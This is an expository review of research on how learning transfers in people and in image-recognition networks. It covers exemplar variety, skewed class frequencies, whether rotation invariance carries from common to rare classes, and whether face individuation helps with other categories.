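In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, Baeck, Maes and colleagues (2016) compared training people on one exemplar of an object with training them on four, keeping the total number of presentations equal. Their 44 participants practised naming briefly shown objects, such as umbrellas, for three days. In each run, they saw the same picture four times for each of 20 objects, and four different pictures once each for another 20. The pictures appeared at low contrast and were followed by masking patterns. The display time shortened after correct answers and lengthened after mistakes. The score was the display time a participant needed, so lower was better.

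On the fourth day, participants who had practised with one umbrella needed more time for a new umbrella than for the familiar one, but less than they had needed at the start, so their learning had partly transferred. For objects practised with four pictures, there was no detectable difference between familiar and new pictures, and the gap was significantly smaller than in the one-picture condition (p = 0.028). The researchers had added 15 participants after seeing weak initial results, so they lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.036, which the result still met.

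A smaller gap between familiar and new pictures does not necessarily mean better recognition of new umbrellas. Throughout training, participants did worse on the objects with four pictures, presumably because they saw each picture only a quarter as often. Baeck and colleagues acknowledge that this lower performance by itself narrows the gap. On the test day, participants still tended to do better overall in the one-picture condition, although the difference was not significant. Ramirez and colleagues measured accuracy on new objects rather than the gap, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

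There was also little learning specific to any object. Average improvement was about 8 milliseconds, less than one 10-millisecond step of the display, and participants did as well with new objects as with new pictures of practised ones. Baeck and colleagues measured this with an index that divides the difference between new objects and trained pictures by the total improvement on the trained pictures. The index is 0 if all of the learning transfers to new objects and 1 if none does. It was 0.13 for the one-picture condition, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 in their earlier studies, where participants had trained on only 20 pictures, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.054). Every participant in the new study saw 100 pictures across the two conditions, so variety in one set of objects may have improved transfer in the other.

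In the experiment with photographs of strangers described earlier, Murphy and colleagues tested both groups on photographs that neither had seen, which avoids the problem with the gap. The group that had seen more varied photographs recognized more of the new ones. But the new photographs showed people who were already familiar, so the result is evidence that varied views of a person help with recognizing that person. It doesn't show whether they help with recognizing other people.

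### Skewed frequencies in human learning

Experiments that vary frequency itself have more mixed results. Carvalho and colleagues found wider generalization with both skewed and evenly distributed categories than with centred ones, so the effect did not require a dominant exemplar.

Language learning offers better evidence that skewed exposure helps. *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* describes experiments by Goldberg, Casenhiser and colleagues, who taught children and adults an invented sentence pattern. Both groups extended the pattern to new cases more successfully if one item had appeared in it much more often than the others. The usual explanation is that the frequent item makes the pattern familiar, and learners then extend it by analogy. The paper proposes that the long tail of rare items contributes more, because it shows learners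 that the pattern applies widely.

That second explanation cannot account for the ShapeNet result. Both conditions showed the same number of objects, and the five other than the dominant one were about equally common, so the skewed sets had no long tail. If skew helps in both cases, it may do so for different reasons.

### Whether networks generalize later than people

The infants' experience might also suit human learners better than networks if the two generalize differently while learning. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) compared people and networks on three categories of invented objects. An algorithm that imitates biological growth generated the objects, and those in the same category descended from the same parent shape. Each category had six training objects, shown in two views each, and both people and networks went through the resulting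 36 images six times. After each pass, they took a test with 51 new images. About half showed new views of the training objects, and the rest showed objects that weren't in the training set.

The researchers defined a generalization lag as training accuracy minus test accuracy, averaged over the passes in which a learner was above chance on the training images and still improving on the tests. The lag was 0.002 for people. Among the six networks, it ranged from 0.048 for ConvNeXt, a modern image network, to about 0.25 for EfficientNet, and was 0.232 for ResNet-50. Neither larger networks nor those more accurate on ImageNet had consistently smaller lags.

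Huber and colleagues interpret this as networks learning in two phases, first picking up features specific to the training images and later refining them into something general. People seem to form general representations from the start. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the two phases. Both people and networks were above chance on new images by the second pass, so the networks did not have to finish memorizing before they could generalize.

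Final accuracy also makes the lag look less like a failure to generalize. For networks, the table gives training accuracy from the best training pass and test accuracy from the best test.

| Learner | Training images | New images |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Older image networks | 92.3% | 74.6% |
| Newer image networks | 96.3% | 83.1% |

The older networks matched people on new images, and the newer ones did better. The networks' lag came from learning the training images more thoroughly. The researchers used one learning rate for every network and no augmentation, so changing either might change the lag. The human figures come from only seven people, because the analysis excluded one participant who started above chance and four who showed no clear learning. All the networks had already trained on ImageNet, unlike those of Ramirez and colleagues, so their lag is weak evidence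 about networks that learn their first six categories from a small set of images.

For these invented categories, neither people nor networks were significantly better at recognizing training objects from new views than new objects from familiar views.

### How both sets of results could be right

The studies differ greatly in how heavily training was concentrated on one object. The ShapeNet sets went from six equally common objects to the equivalent of 4.8 such objects, so they kept most of their variety. The Toybox networks with the highest error were trained on only one object per category. A mild skew could therefore help while an extreme one does harm. An experiment could test this, and look for the best share for the dominant object, by raising that share in steps from 17% to 100% while keeping the number of images fixed.

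It is harder to say why a mild skew would help at all. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that chains of similar images connect very different views, which helps the network discover the features that matter for the category. If those features concern how any object's appearance changes with the viewpoint, the network might learn them as well from a few objects as from many. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021), networks trained on transformed views of five objects per class became about as invariant as those trained on 500. Better coverage of the dominant object's views seems an unlikely reason, because even sampling already provided about 100 views of each object, and the gains in the Toybox experiments became small after ten views. However, ShapeNet's computer-generated views may vary more than frames from a video of someone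 holding a toy, in which case additional views would keep helping for longer.

Concentrated training may also help because models learn faster from it. It shortened the plateau in the biography experiments and helped models start learning arithmetic, but part of that advantage faded as training continued. Ramirez and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so their results could reflect faster learning or a better final representation. Measuring accuracy on new objects after each pass would show whether models trained on the even sets were catching up.

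Separating the effect of frequency from that of view variety would require a third kind of training set. The dominant chair would still supply 210 images per category, but only 100 would be different views and the rest would be repeats. If networks did as well with this set as with 210 different views, the chair's frequency would be enough to explain the benefit. If they did no better than with even sampling, the extra views would be responsible. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) instead varies the range of views and keeps frequency fixed. Each of its 50 objects has 4,000 images, but some objects appear in every orientation and others in only a few.

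## Whether invariances learned on common categories reach rare ones

Suppose a network learns to read handwritten characters that can appear at any angle. It trains on thousands of images of one character and only five of another. The common character provides plenty of evidence that rotation doesn't change what a character is. If the network learns this as a general rule, it should recognize the rare character at angles that none of the five images show. If it learns to handle rotation separately for each character, it should often misread the rare one at those angles.

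### Measuring invariance for each class

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, compared a classifier's output probabilities before and after a transformation such as a rotation. If P(j) is the probability of label j for the original image and Q(j) is its probability for the transformed image, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two outputs is

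sum over labels j of P(j) × ln[P(j)/Q(j)].

The expected KL divergence (eKLD) is the KL divergence averaged over many images and randomly chosen transformations. It is zero if transformations never change the output, and higher values mean less invariance.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an upright image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If rotating the image changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. If rotation reverses the probabilities, the divergence is 1.76.

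eKLD does not measure whether the answers are right. A classifier that gave every image the same wrong label with the same confidence would have an eKLD of zero. eKLD also depends on confidence, since swapping two class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 4.50, while swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.76. It is therefore best read alongside accuracy.

### Invariance falls with class size

Zhou and colleagues used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of small images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters. They removed images until the class sizes followed a power law with exponent 2, with a minimum of five images per class. The largest class had 4,828 of the 7,864 training images. At that exponent, only six classes have more than 100 images, and about 20 have the minimum.

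They made three versions of the data by rotating each character by a random angle, changing the brightness of the background, or thickening or thinning the strokes. Each training image received one random transformation that stayed fixed throughout training, so in the rotation version a class of five images showed only five angles. For each version, they trained classifiers on 30 datasets with different random choices of which characters were common, so the shapes of particular characters are unlikely to explain the results. They then measured eKLD for each class, using new transformations of test images.

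For all three transformations, the classifiers were less invariant on smaller classes. They were much less invariant to rotation for a character with five images than for one with thousands, although rotation works the same way for both. A simpler convolutional network showed the same pattern.

### Variety matters more than repetition

The small classes might do badly simply because the network sees them less often. Zhou and colleagues tested a common remedy, delayed resampling, in which training starts with ordinary sampling and later draws equally from every class. In the character experiments, they switched after 30 of 50 passes through the data. Resampling generally lowered eKLD for classes of a given size, but the network remained clearly less invariant on small classes than on large ones.

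This result is more striking given how often the rare images are repeated. If each pass keeps its original length, an image in a five-image class appears about 640 times during the last 20 passes, while an image in the largest class appears less than once on average. Resampling can help keep rare classes from merging, as described earlier, but it cannot add images from new angles.

In another experiment, every class started with five original images, and the researchers enlarged some classes by adding more transformed versions of those five. Invariance still rose with class size, so more transformed versions of the same drawings are enough to increase it, even without handwriting from more people.

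Larger classes in this control also appeared more often, so the control alone doesn't separate variety from frequency. The resampling experiment helps separate them because it showed small classes more often without adding variety, and much of the gap remained. Together, the two results suggest that learning depends mainly on the variety of examples in a class. A stricter test would show all classes equally often from the first training step, with each small class limited to five fixed images.

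### Learning the transformation from common classes

A programmer who knows the relevant transformation can use data augmentation to add variety to small classes that lack it. But many transformations, such as changing the scenery behind an object, are hard to program, so Zhou and colleagues developed generative invariance transfer, which learns the transformations from the dataset itself.

They trained a network called MUNIT to alter an image using a random code. MUNIT receives no class label, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to any class. When training the classifier, the researchers typically replaced up to half of each batch with altered images and kept the original labels. Outside the character experiments, they usually altered only images from classes with fewer images than a set limit, because the generated images were of lower quality than real ones.

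With this method, eKLD became more even across class sizes. It fell most for the smallest classes and sometimes rose for the largest, which already had enough real variety. The table shows test accuracy, with every class weighted equally, for models trained with an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling | Delayed resampling | Resampling with generated images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
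| Characters, varied background | 39.5% | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| Characters, varied stroke thickness | 39.5% | 39.5% | 49.2% |
| German traffic signs | 68.9% | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.7% | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 16.3% | 17.0% | 17.4% |
| iNaturalist | 47.3% | 57.6% | 55.0% |

The paper gives the same ordinary-sampling figure and margin of error for both character datasets, so one entry may be a copying error. An error there would not affect the comparison between the last two columns.

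Resampling alone does not reliably help. It raised accuracy by 10 points on iNaturalist, a dataset covering 8,142 species, but lowered it on traffic signs. Its timing also matters. Balancing the classes from the start gave 55.1% accuracy on traffic signs and 69.2% on CIFAR-10, both lower than with ordinary sampling.

Generated images helped on six of the seven datasets, but they may have taught more than the intended invariance. On characters with varied backgrounds, they gave higher accuracy than unlimited use of the true background transformation, which reached 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that MUNIT had also learned natural variation in the handwriting. On characters with varied stroke thickness, the true transformation reached 53.6%, higher than the generated images.

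The researchers did not try generative transfer on rotation because they knew of no case in which a network like MUNIT had learned to rotate images. In single runs on iNaturalist, the method lowered accuracy, possibly because the generator could not preserve the differences between so many species. RandAugment, a ready-made set of image changes, did better than generative transfer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss, at 78.8% and 45.5%, but did worse with a loss designed for imbalanced data.

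*Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10 images with small rotations. Its remedy does cover rotation. One network takes an image without its label and predicts a range of suitable geometric changes, such as rotations and shifts. A classifier then averages its predictions over several transformed versions of the image. This lowered eKLD, especially for rare classes. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was ten times the size of its smallest, accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary network. Unlike generative transfer, the method requires its designers to specify the general family of changes in advance.

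### Why networks may learn the same transformation class by class

During training, a network can correctly label rotated images of common characters by learning what each one looks like at many angles, without learning a general way to handle rotation that works for every character. Zhou and colleagues left open why networks tend to learn rotation separately for each class.

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) offers an explanation. It first shows that an invariance can fail to transfer between classes even when no class is rare. Perin and Deny rotated the handwritten digits of MNIST to eight angles and trained networks on all of these images except the upright ones of a single digit. Although the networks had seen the other nine digits at every angle, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much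 worse on the missing upright images than on new images from the rest of the dataset. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

Their theory treats a network with infinitely wide layers as a form of kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from the labels of the training images, using the similarities between all the images. The architecture fixes those similarities before training, so an upright 5 never becomes more similar to a rotated 5, however many rotated 3s the network trains on.

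A case with four images shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. The images show a 4 and a 6, each upright and upside down. Let the similarity between the two orientations of a digit be a, let the similarity between any 4 and any 6 be b, and let every image have a similarity of 1 with itself. The 4s have the label +1 and the 6s have the label −1. If the upright 4 is missing from training, Perin and Deny's formula gives a prediction error of

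[1/(1 − 2b + a)] / M,

where M is the average of 1/(1 + 2b + a), 1/(1 − a), 1/(1 − a) and 1/(1 − 2b + a). These four denominators are the strengths of the patterns that a Fourier transform finds in the similarities. The numerator uses the pattern that separates the 4s from the 6s. If the error is below 1, the prediction has the correct sign.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the error is 0.67 and the network recognizes the missing 4. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the error is 2.01 and the network classifies it as a 6. The second case is realistic because an upside-down 4 can look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

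In this theory, transfer succeeds when classes are far apart or when training covers many closely spaced angles, so that a missing view has near neighbours with the right label. Perin and Deny's trained networks followed this pattern. Their accuracy rose gradually as the number of training angles increased, with no sudden improvement that might indicate a learned rule.

An architecture can also have the invariance built in. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions before the output layer can treat shifted images identically in every class, including classes whose images were never shifted in training. The same design gave low errors on rotation in tests, but it does not guarantee them.

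The theory's main limitation is that it assumes similarities stay fixed, while networks of ordinary width can change their internal distances during training. Perin and Deny found that the theory matched the ordinary networks they tested on digits, but they say they cannot rule out better transfer with other datasets, architectures or starting weights.

### When invariance does spread

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* found that networks transferred some of what they learned about rotation between objects. The networks saw some of 50 objects in every orientation and the rest in only a few. As the number of objects shown in every orientation rose from 10 to 40, the networks got better at identifying the rest in orientations missing from those objects' training images.

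Most of the improvement was for rotations within the picture plane, which turn the image without revealing another side of the object. Views that revealed another side mostly remained difficult. Transfer also occurred between categories, for example when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the others were asymmetric abstract shapes.

The responses of individual units near the output suggest a possible mechanism. Some units responded similarly to familiar and unfamiliar orientations of an object that the network had seen in only some orientations during training, and networks with more of this invariance were more accurate. The amount of invariance closely followed the amount for objects seen in all orientations, as would happen if the network used the same features for both groups. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the units to see whether accuracy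 changed.

Two differences may explain why transfer was better here than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Every object had the same number of training images, so the partly seen objects lacked variety but were not rare. At least ten objects also had full variation, whereas only six of Zhou and colleagues' characters had more than 100 images. A network may need many varied classes before a general solution becomes easier to learn than a separate one for each class. An experiment could test this by keeping the rare classes fixed and increasing the number of common ones.

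How researchers measure invariance also matters. *MindSet* (2024) describes earlier work in which networks trained on randomly rotated objects became invariant to rotation even for new classes. Researchers can test this without using the network's predicted labels, by checking whether rotated views of an object have more similar representations than views of different objects. Zhou and colleagues measured only the output probabilities, so their networks could have had fairly invariant features for a rare character but an output layer fitted poorly because there were only five images.

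*Domain Generalization In Robust Invariant Representation* (2023) trained a network on rotated images of the digits 0 to 4, then used its representations to distinguish pairs of an image and its rotated copy from pairs of images from different classes. The representations were also largely invariant to rotation for the digits 5 to 9, which were not in the training data.

### Larger and pretrained models

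Larger models can also fail to transfer invariances between classes, although varied training can reduce these failures. The studies mostly vary the examples in some classes but not others, rather than measuring invariance across a range of class sizes.

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested 11 pretrained models, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They made images of 54 kinds of object and fine-tuned the models on objects in a standard setting. Changing one factor then lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. Changing the object's pose lowered it by 50 points, and changing the colour of the lighting lowered it by 3.

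The researchers then varied one factor at a time in half of the classes. For the other classes, they report an average gap of 50 points, with gaps of 60 for pose and 50 for lighting colour. Seeing variation in some classes appeared to make the models less robust on the rest. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the table's caption describes the 50 points as a difference between the two groups of classes, which can't be compared directly with the earlier drop of 20. Only classes very similar to the varied ones had clearly smaller gaps.

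This harm could arise if a model treats the variation as a clue to the label. If only some classes appear under coloured light, coloured light is evidence for those classes. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar shortcut with drawing styles. They trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs of all classes and added different sets of non-photographic images. The table shows accuracy on sketches of classes held back for the test.

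| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, without sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
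| Four other styles and sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of other classes gave no benefit when those classes were possible answers, probably because the models learned to answer any sketch with one of them. It did help when those classes were not possible answers. Some knowledge of sketches therefore transfers, but a bias toward familiar combinations of class and style can hide it. The sketches that helped came from a different collection than those that did not, so other differences between the collections may have contributed.

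Transfer almost completely failed for "quickdraw" images (rough doodles). A model trained on doodles of some classes recognized 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other classes. Removing the names of styles from the captions brought the final representations of doodles closer to those of other images, yet accuracy on the other classes fell to 0.7%. In earlier layers, doodles still shared fewer important units with other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that transfer requires shared processing throughout the network as well as similar final representations.

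Transfer would be easy if a representation were the sum of one part for the object and another for its orientation. Turning any object upside down would then add the same vector to its representation, so a network could learn that vector from common classes and apply it to a single view of a rare one. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that this structure allows perfect generalization from a few combinations. In its experiments, training on a wider range of combinations encouraged this structure, while more data alone did not. The pretrained models CLIP and DINO did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

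Pretrained networks can also contain information about a transformation that later stages fail to use. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) applied a linear readout to the representations of a handwritten character and a rotated copy. The readout identified which of nine angles separated them 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the image network, compared with 11% for guessing. Models that combine such networks with a language model still failed to use this information. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) instead uses large pretrained models to make an ordinary classifier invariant at test time, without further dataset-specific training.

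*SciLT* (2026) reports that on long-tailed versions of the image datasets ImageNet and Places365, fine-tuning a pretrained model helped rare classes more than common ones. On iNaturalist, the overall gain was small, and accuracy on common classes fell slightly compared with training from scratch. These are accuracy results, so they don't establish that the rare classes gained invariance from the common ones. Classes that are rare in the fine-tuning data may also have been common in the pretraining data, so the model could already have seen them in many settings.

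## Whether a discrimination learned on one category carries over to new ones

A network has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as a change of angle, and detect the ones that do, which depend on its task. If the task is to name the category, which psychologists call basic-level categorization, the network has to give Bob and Ted the same label, "face". If the task is to tell members of the category apart, which they call individuation, it has to give Bob and Ted different labels. A network can learn either task from the same photographs, shown equally often.

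If training a network to tell faces apart also makes it easier for the network to tell cups apart, it has learned something not specific to faces. Psychologists became interested in this possibility because of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. In some studies, it also responded to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. Garrison Cottrell's group at the University of California, San Diego built network models to explain why a face area would respond to other categories.

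### Learning to individuate a new category

Joyce and Cottrell (2003), in *Solving the Visual Expertise Mystery*, used small images of faces, books, cans, cups and Greebles (invented objects that look much alike). Each category had 12 individuals, with five images of each that differed only by a one-pixel shift or a rotation of up to three degrees. Fixed filters and a statistical compression step reduced each image to 40 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 60 units learned from these numbers.

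All the networks first learned to name the four familiar categories. Some, called basic networks, learned nothing else. Expert networks also learned to identify ten individuals in one category, such as ten cans. Both kinds trained on the same images, so any difference between them came from the task, not from how often they had seen an exemplar. The networks then had to name Greebles and identify ten of them while continuing their original task.

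The researchers saved each network at several points in its first phase, up to 5,120 passes through the images, and began Greeble training from every saved copy. Basic networks took the longest to learn the Greebles, and a longer first phase did not help them. Networks that were experts on faces, cans, cups or books all learned faster, and their advantage grew with the length of the first phase. Face experts benefited most from the extra training.

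Tong, Joyce and Cottrell published a fuller set of these simulations in 2008. Cottrell (2018) summarizes the work in *Why is the Fusiform Face Area Recruited for Other Domains of Expertise?* and points out a surprising result. The expert networks had nearly mastered their first task within 100 passes, yet further training on it kept reducing the time they later needed to learn Greebles. Training far past mastery would usually be expected to make a network less adaptable.

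An expert network had 14 outputs in the first phase and a basic network had four, so the expert's task was also harder. To control for this, Cottrell's group used images of letters in different fonts. One network identified the letter and another identified the font. Both used the same images and number of outputs, and their tasks were equally difficult. According to Cottrell, the result was the same. This makes it much less likely that any difficult task would have prepared the network equally well.

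These experiments mainly measured how long a network took to reach the set error level at which Greeble training stopped. A network that reaches that level sooner is not necessarily more accurate on new images, especially when the images of each individual are as similar as they were here.

### How fine discrimination spreads out responses

The networks that learned the Greebles faster had hidden units that responded less steeply, on average, to changes in their input. Joyce and Cottrell had originally expected the opposite. These units respond steeply in the middle of their input range and hardly at all near its ends. Since weights change faster where the response is steep, Joyce and Cottrell thought that expert networks might learn faster by keeping their units in the steep range.

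A better predictor was the variance of the hidden units' activity across different Greebles. A network trained only to label faces as "face" can represent them all similarly, but one trained to identify individuals must spread their representations apart, which Cottrell calls a spreading transform. In the expert networks, variance increased most for the category whose members they learned to tell apart, but it also increased for the categories they only named and, somewhat, for Greebles, which they had not yet seen.

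A simple case shows why variance would speed up learning. Suppose a hidden unit's activity is δ above its average for one Greeble and δ below it for another. An output unit with weight w has to answer +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The average squared loss is ½(1 − wδ)², so gradient descent in small steps gives dw/dt = δ(1 − wδ). If u = wδ is the size of the output, then

du/dt = δ²(1 − u).

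Here δ² is the variance of the unit's activity across the two Greebles. Doubling δ cuts the learning time to a quarter. If the hidden layer responds identically to both Greebles, δ is zero, and the output weight cannot separate them until the hidden weights change. In the simulations, the hidden weights also changed during training, so training times need not follow this equation exactly.

Across all the networks, the variance on Greebles before Greeble training correlated at −0.83 with the time needed to learn them. The correlation was −0.53 among the expert networks alone. Among the ten basic networks it was −0.21, which is well within the range of chance. Much of the overall correlation therefore seems to reflect the difference between the two kinds of network. Some of the correlation within the expert group may come from the face experts, which had the highest variance and the shortest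 learning times.

Greater variance also doesn't always improve recognition. If every activity in the hidden layer doubled, δ would double and the network would learn its output weights faster, but Bob's photographs would overlap with Ted's as much as before. Accuracy on new photographs improves only if the distances between individuals grow relative to the distances between images of the same individual.

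### Experience and the link between face and object skill

A later model from Cottrell's group addressed differences between people. In 2014, Gauthier and colleagues had tested 256 people on their memory for faces and for eight other categories, such as cars and leaves. Face scores explained 59% of the variation in object scores among people who reported the most experience with the other categories, but almost none among those who reported the least. They concluded that one general visual ability underlies both skills but affects object recognition only when people have enough experience with the objects.

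Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016), in *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, built one network for each participant. The participant's face recognition score determined the number of hidden units, from 2 to 20. Their self-rated experience with a category, from 1 to 9, determined the number of different training images of each individual, from 4 to 12. Every network first learned to identify ten faces, then also ten kinds each of butterfly, car and leaf. As experience increased, the variance shared by face and object accuracy rose from almost zero to 61%, and from 5% to 83% in a larger simulation with 1,000 networks.

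The paper describes experience as how often individual exemplars appear, but its method changes several things at once. The table shows what the paper's formulas give when all three object categories in a network move from the lowest experience rating to the highest. Each pass has 480 presentations in total.

| Per object category | Lowest experience | Highest experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distinct training images | 40 | 120 |
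| Presentations per pass | 80 | 120 |
| Presentations of each image per pass | 2 | 1 |

With more experience, the model was trained on three times as many different images, each repeated half as often, and the category appeared moderately more often overall, so the effect of experience in this model comes mainly from the variety of images.

Another simulation used the same procedure but required the networks only to classify the objects as butterflies, cars or leaves, while still telling faces apart. The common variance was 32% at the lowest level of experience and 41% at the highest, with no steady increase between them. More experience with a category therefore strengthened the link with face skill only when the networks had to tell its members apart.

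This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the naming task was easy. Wang and colleagues point out that almost every network did fairly well at it, even with few hidden units. Object accuracy therefore varied little, which left little for face accuracy to explain. A naming task as hard as individuation, like the one with letters and fonts, would have made the comparison fairer.

The correlation alone also does not establish that learning faces helped with objects. The number of hidden units limited both skills, so a larger network could do better at both even if nothing transferred between them. Comparing these networks with others that had never learned faces would test for transfer. The correlation does suggest that the two tasks did not compete much for the same units.

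Hidden-layer responses provide more direct evidence. A network that had learned faces but had not yet been trained on objects spread its responses to butterflies, cars and leaves about as widely as its responses to faces. Wang and colleagues then compared two networks with 50 hidden units each, one trained on 3 images of each individual object and the other on 12. Both correctly identified 87.5% of new face images. The 3-image network correctly identified 16.7% of new object images, and the 12-image network 83.3%. The 12-image network also spread its responses more widely in every direction.

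In the network trained on more varied images, individuals were mostly farther apart, but so were different images of the same individual, so the wider spread cannot fully explain the higher accuracy. Twelve images also give a better idea than three of how a car or leaf varies.

### Networks trained on general objects

Comparisons of object-trained and face-trained networks provide strong evidence against the idea that learning to tell faces apart is good preparation for other fine discriminations. In *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) found that networks optimized for general object categorization were a better starting point for learning expert discriminations than networks optimized for face recognition. If learning to tell faces apart produced a generally useful way to distinguish similar things, the face networks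 should have done better.

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2019), in *Visual Expertise and the Familiar Face Advantage*, had found the same order with bird species and car models. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on either faces or about 600 categories of objects and animals, excluding all birds and vehicles. Both training sets had the same total number of images. They measured how well each network's representations distinguished pairs of photographs of the same species or car model from pairs showing different ones.

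Learning to tell faces apart transferred well to new faces but poorly to other categories. The face-trained network did much better than the object-trained network on unfamiliar faces. The object-trained network did substantially better on both birds and cars, before and after further training on them. Expanding the face set to 8,051 people made almost no difference to these results.

Blauch and colleagues also trained one network on the standard labels and another on coarser, everyday labels for the same photographs. The finer standard labels moderately improved discrimination of birds. For cars, the effect was very small, and it reversed direction after the networks trained on cars.

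Fine labels had a clearer benefit in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023). Networks pretrained on ImageNet21k, a very large image collection, did better on ImageNet1k when pretraining used the finest labels instead of coarser ones. The paper proves that, for data with a certain hierarchical structure, networks trained on coarse labels learn only common or easy features well, while those trained on fine labels also learn rarer ones. The rarer features help with images where the common ones are weak or missing. In practice, the benefit required a meaningful label hierarchy and a good match between the pretraining task and the later one, and faces and birds may not match well enough.

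Another comparison used the inversion effect, the drop in accuracy when images are upside down. People show a larger drop for faces than for most objects. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, further trained separate copies of an object-trained VGG-16, each on 30 classes of 100 images. Depending on the copy, the classes were kinds of object, bird species, individual people or individual birds.

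The inversion effect was about as large for individual birds as for faces, and smaller for species and objects. But each kind of image showed the effect only in the network trained on it, so a network trained to tell people apart showed no inversion effect for individual birds. The 30 measurements in each comparison came from batches of image pairs rather than separately trained networks, so they don't show how much the effect would vary between training runs. The inversion effect also measures how much a network relies on upright images rather than how well it tells things apart.

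### Why the two sets of results differ

The experiments that favour transfer and those that oppose it asked different things of their comparison networks.

| | Joyce and Cottrell | Blauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer of 60 units | 16 layers |
| Fine discrimination learned first | Ten faces, cans, cups or books | Up to 8,051 people |
| Comparison network | Names four very different categories | Names about 600 categories |
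| Images the two networks saw | The same | Different |
| New categories | Greebles | Bird species and car models |
| Measure | Training time | Accuracy at matching pairs |

Joyce and Cottrell trained networks on the same images but different tasks. Their results are good evidence that learning to tell members of one category apart can create features that help with another. But the comparison network could separate cups from books with a few coarse features, and nothing in its training rewarded finer ones.

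The object-trained network in the other experiment also had to learn fine distinctions, because some of its hundreds of categories resemble one another, but it learned them from far more varied images. A face network can recognize people without representing plumage or the shape of a headlight. Individuation may still have an effect, since the images and the task both differed between the two networks, but the poor transfer from faces to birds suggests that a wide range of training images matters more than how finely the network divides one narrow category. The comparison by Kanwisher and colleagues, also between faces and general objects, supports the same conclusion.

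The size of the network may matter too. In the Cottrell group's models, the filters were fixed and the compression step used images from all four familiar categories, so only the hidden layer could adapt to faces. In a deep network trained on faces, every layer can adapt, so early layers may lose information needed to tell birds apart. Blauch and colleagues likewise suggest that the content of the images had a larger effect than the task in their deeper networks, which were trained on many more images.

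The comparison of fine and coarse labels comes closest to combining the two designs, because it used a deep network and kept the images the same. Its weak and inconsistent result counts against a large general benefit from finer labels, but even those labels identified kinds of object, not individuals. A stricter test, which none of these studies ran, would train a deep network on many categories, using either labels for individual cups, dogs and chairs or category labels alone, and then measure how well it distinguishes members of a category left out of training. Repeating the test with one individual shown more often than the rest would show whether exemplar frequency has an additional effect.

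### Individuation and naming in people

Training can change how people see items they haven't practised, but the change doesn't always extend far. Collins and Behrmann (2020), in *Exemplar learning reveals the representational origins of expert category perception*, trained people for 20 days to find particular exemplars in a visual search task. Some participants trained on faces of another race and others on invented objects. The researchers used ratings of how similar pairs looked to estimate the distances between exemplars before, during and after training.

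For faces, the distances changed more among the trained exemplars than among the untrained ones, but this difference was much smaller for the invented objects. Practice with a few members therefore seems to reorganize an unfamiliar category more broadly, while changes in a category people already know well are more limited to the exemplars they practised. This differs from learning frequent items sooner, because the distances among untrained objects changed too. However, this is still transfer within a category, not to a new one.

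In a 2011 experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, brief practice at telling apart individual faces of another race improved people's discrimination of new faces from that race. An equally demanding task that used the same training faces but did not require telling individuals apart produced no such improvement.

Recent experiments use invented "alien" faces to control people's experience more fully. Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026), in *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, taught one group to name 25 faces from race A and to sort other faces by whether they belonged to race B. Afterwards, they were better at recognizing faces from race A and worse at recognizing those from race B. Practice at telling race A faces apart evidently did not transfer to race B strongly enough to offset the effect of sorting race B faces by category.

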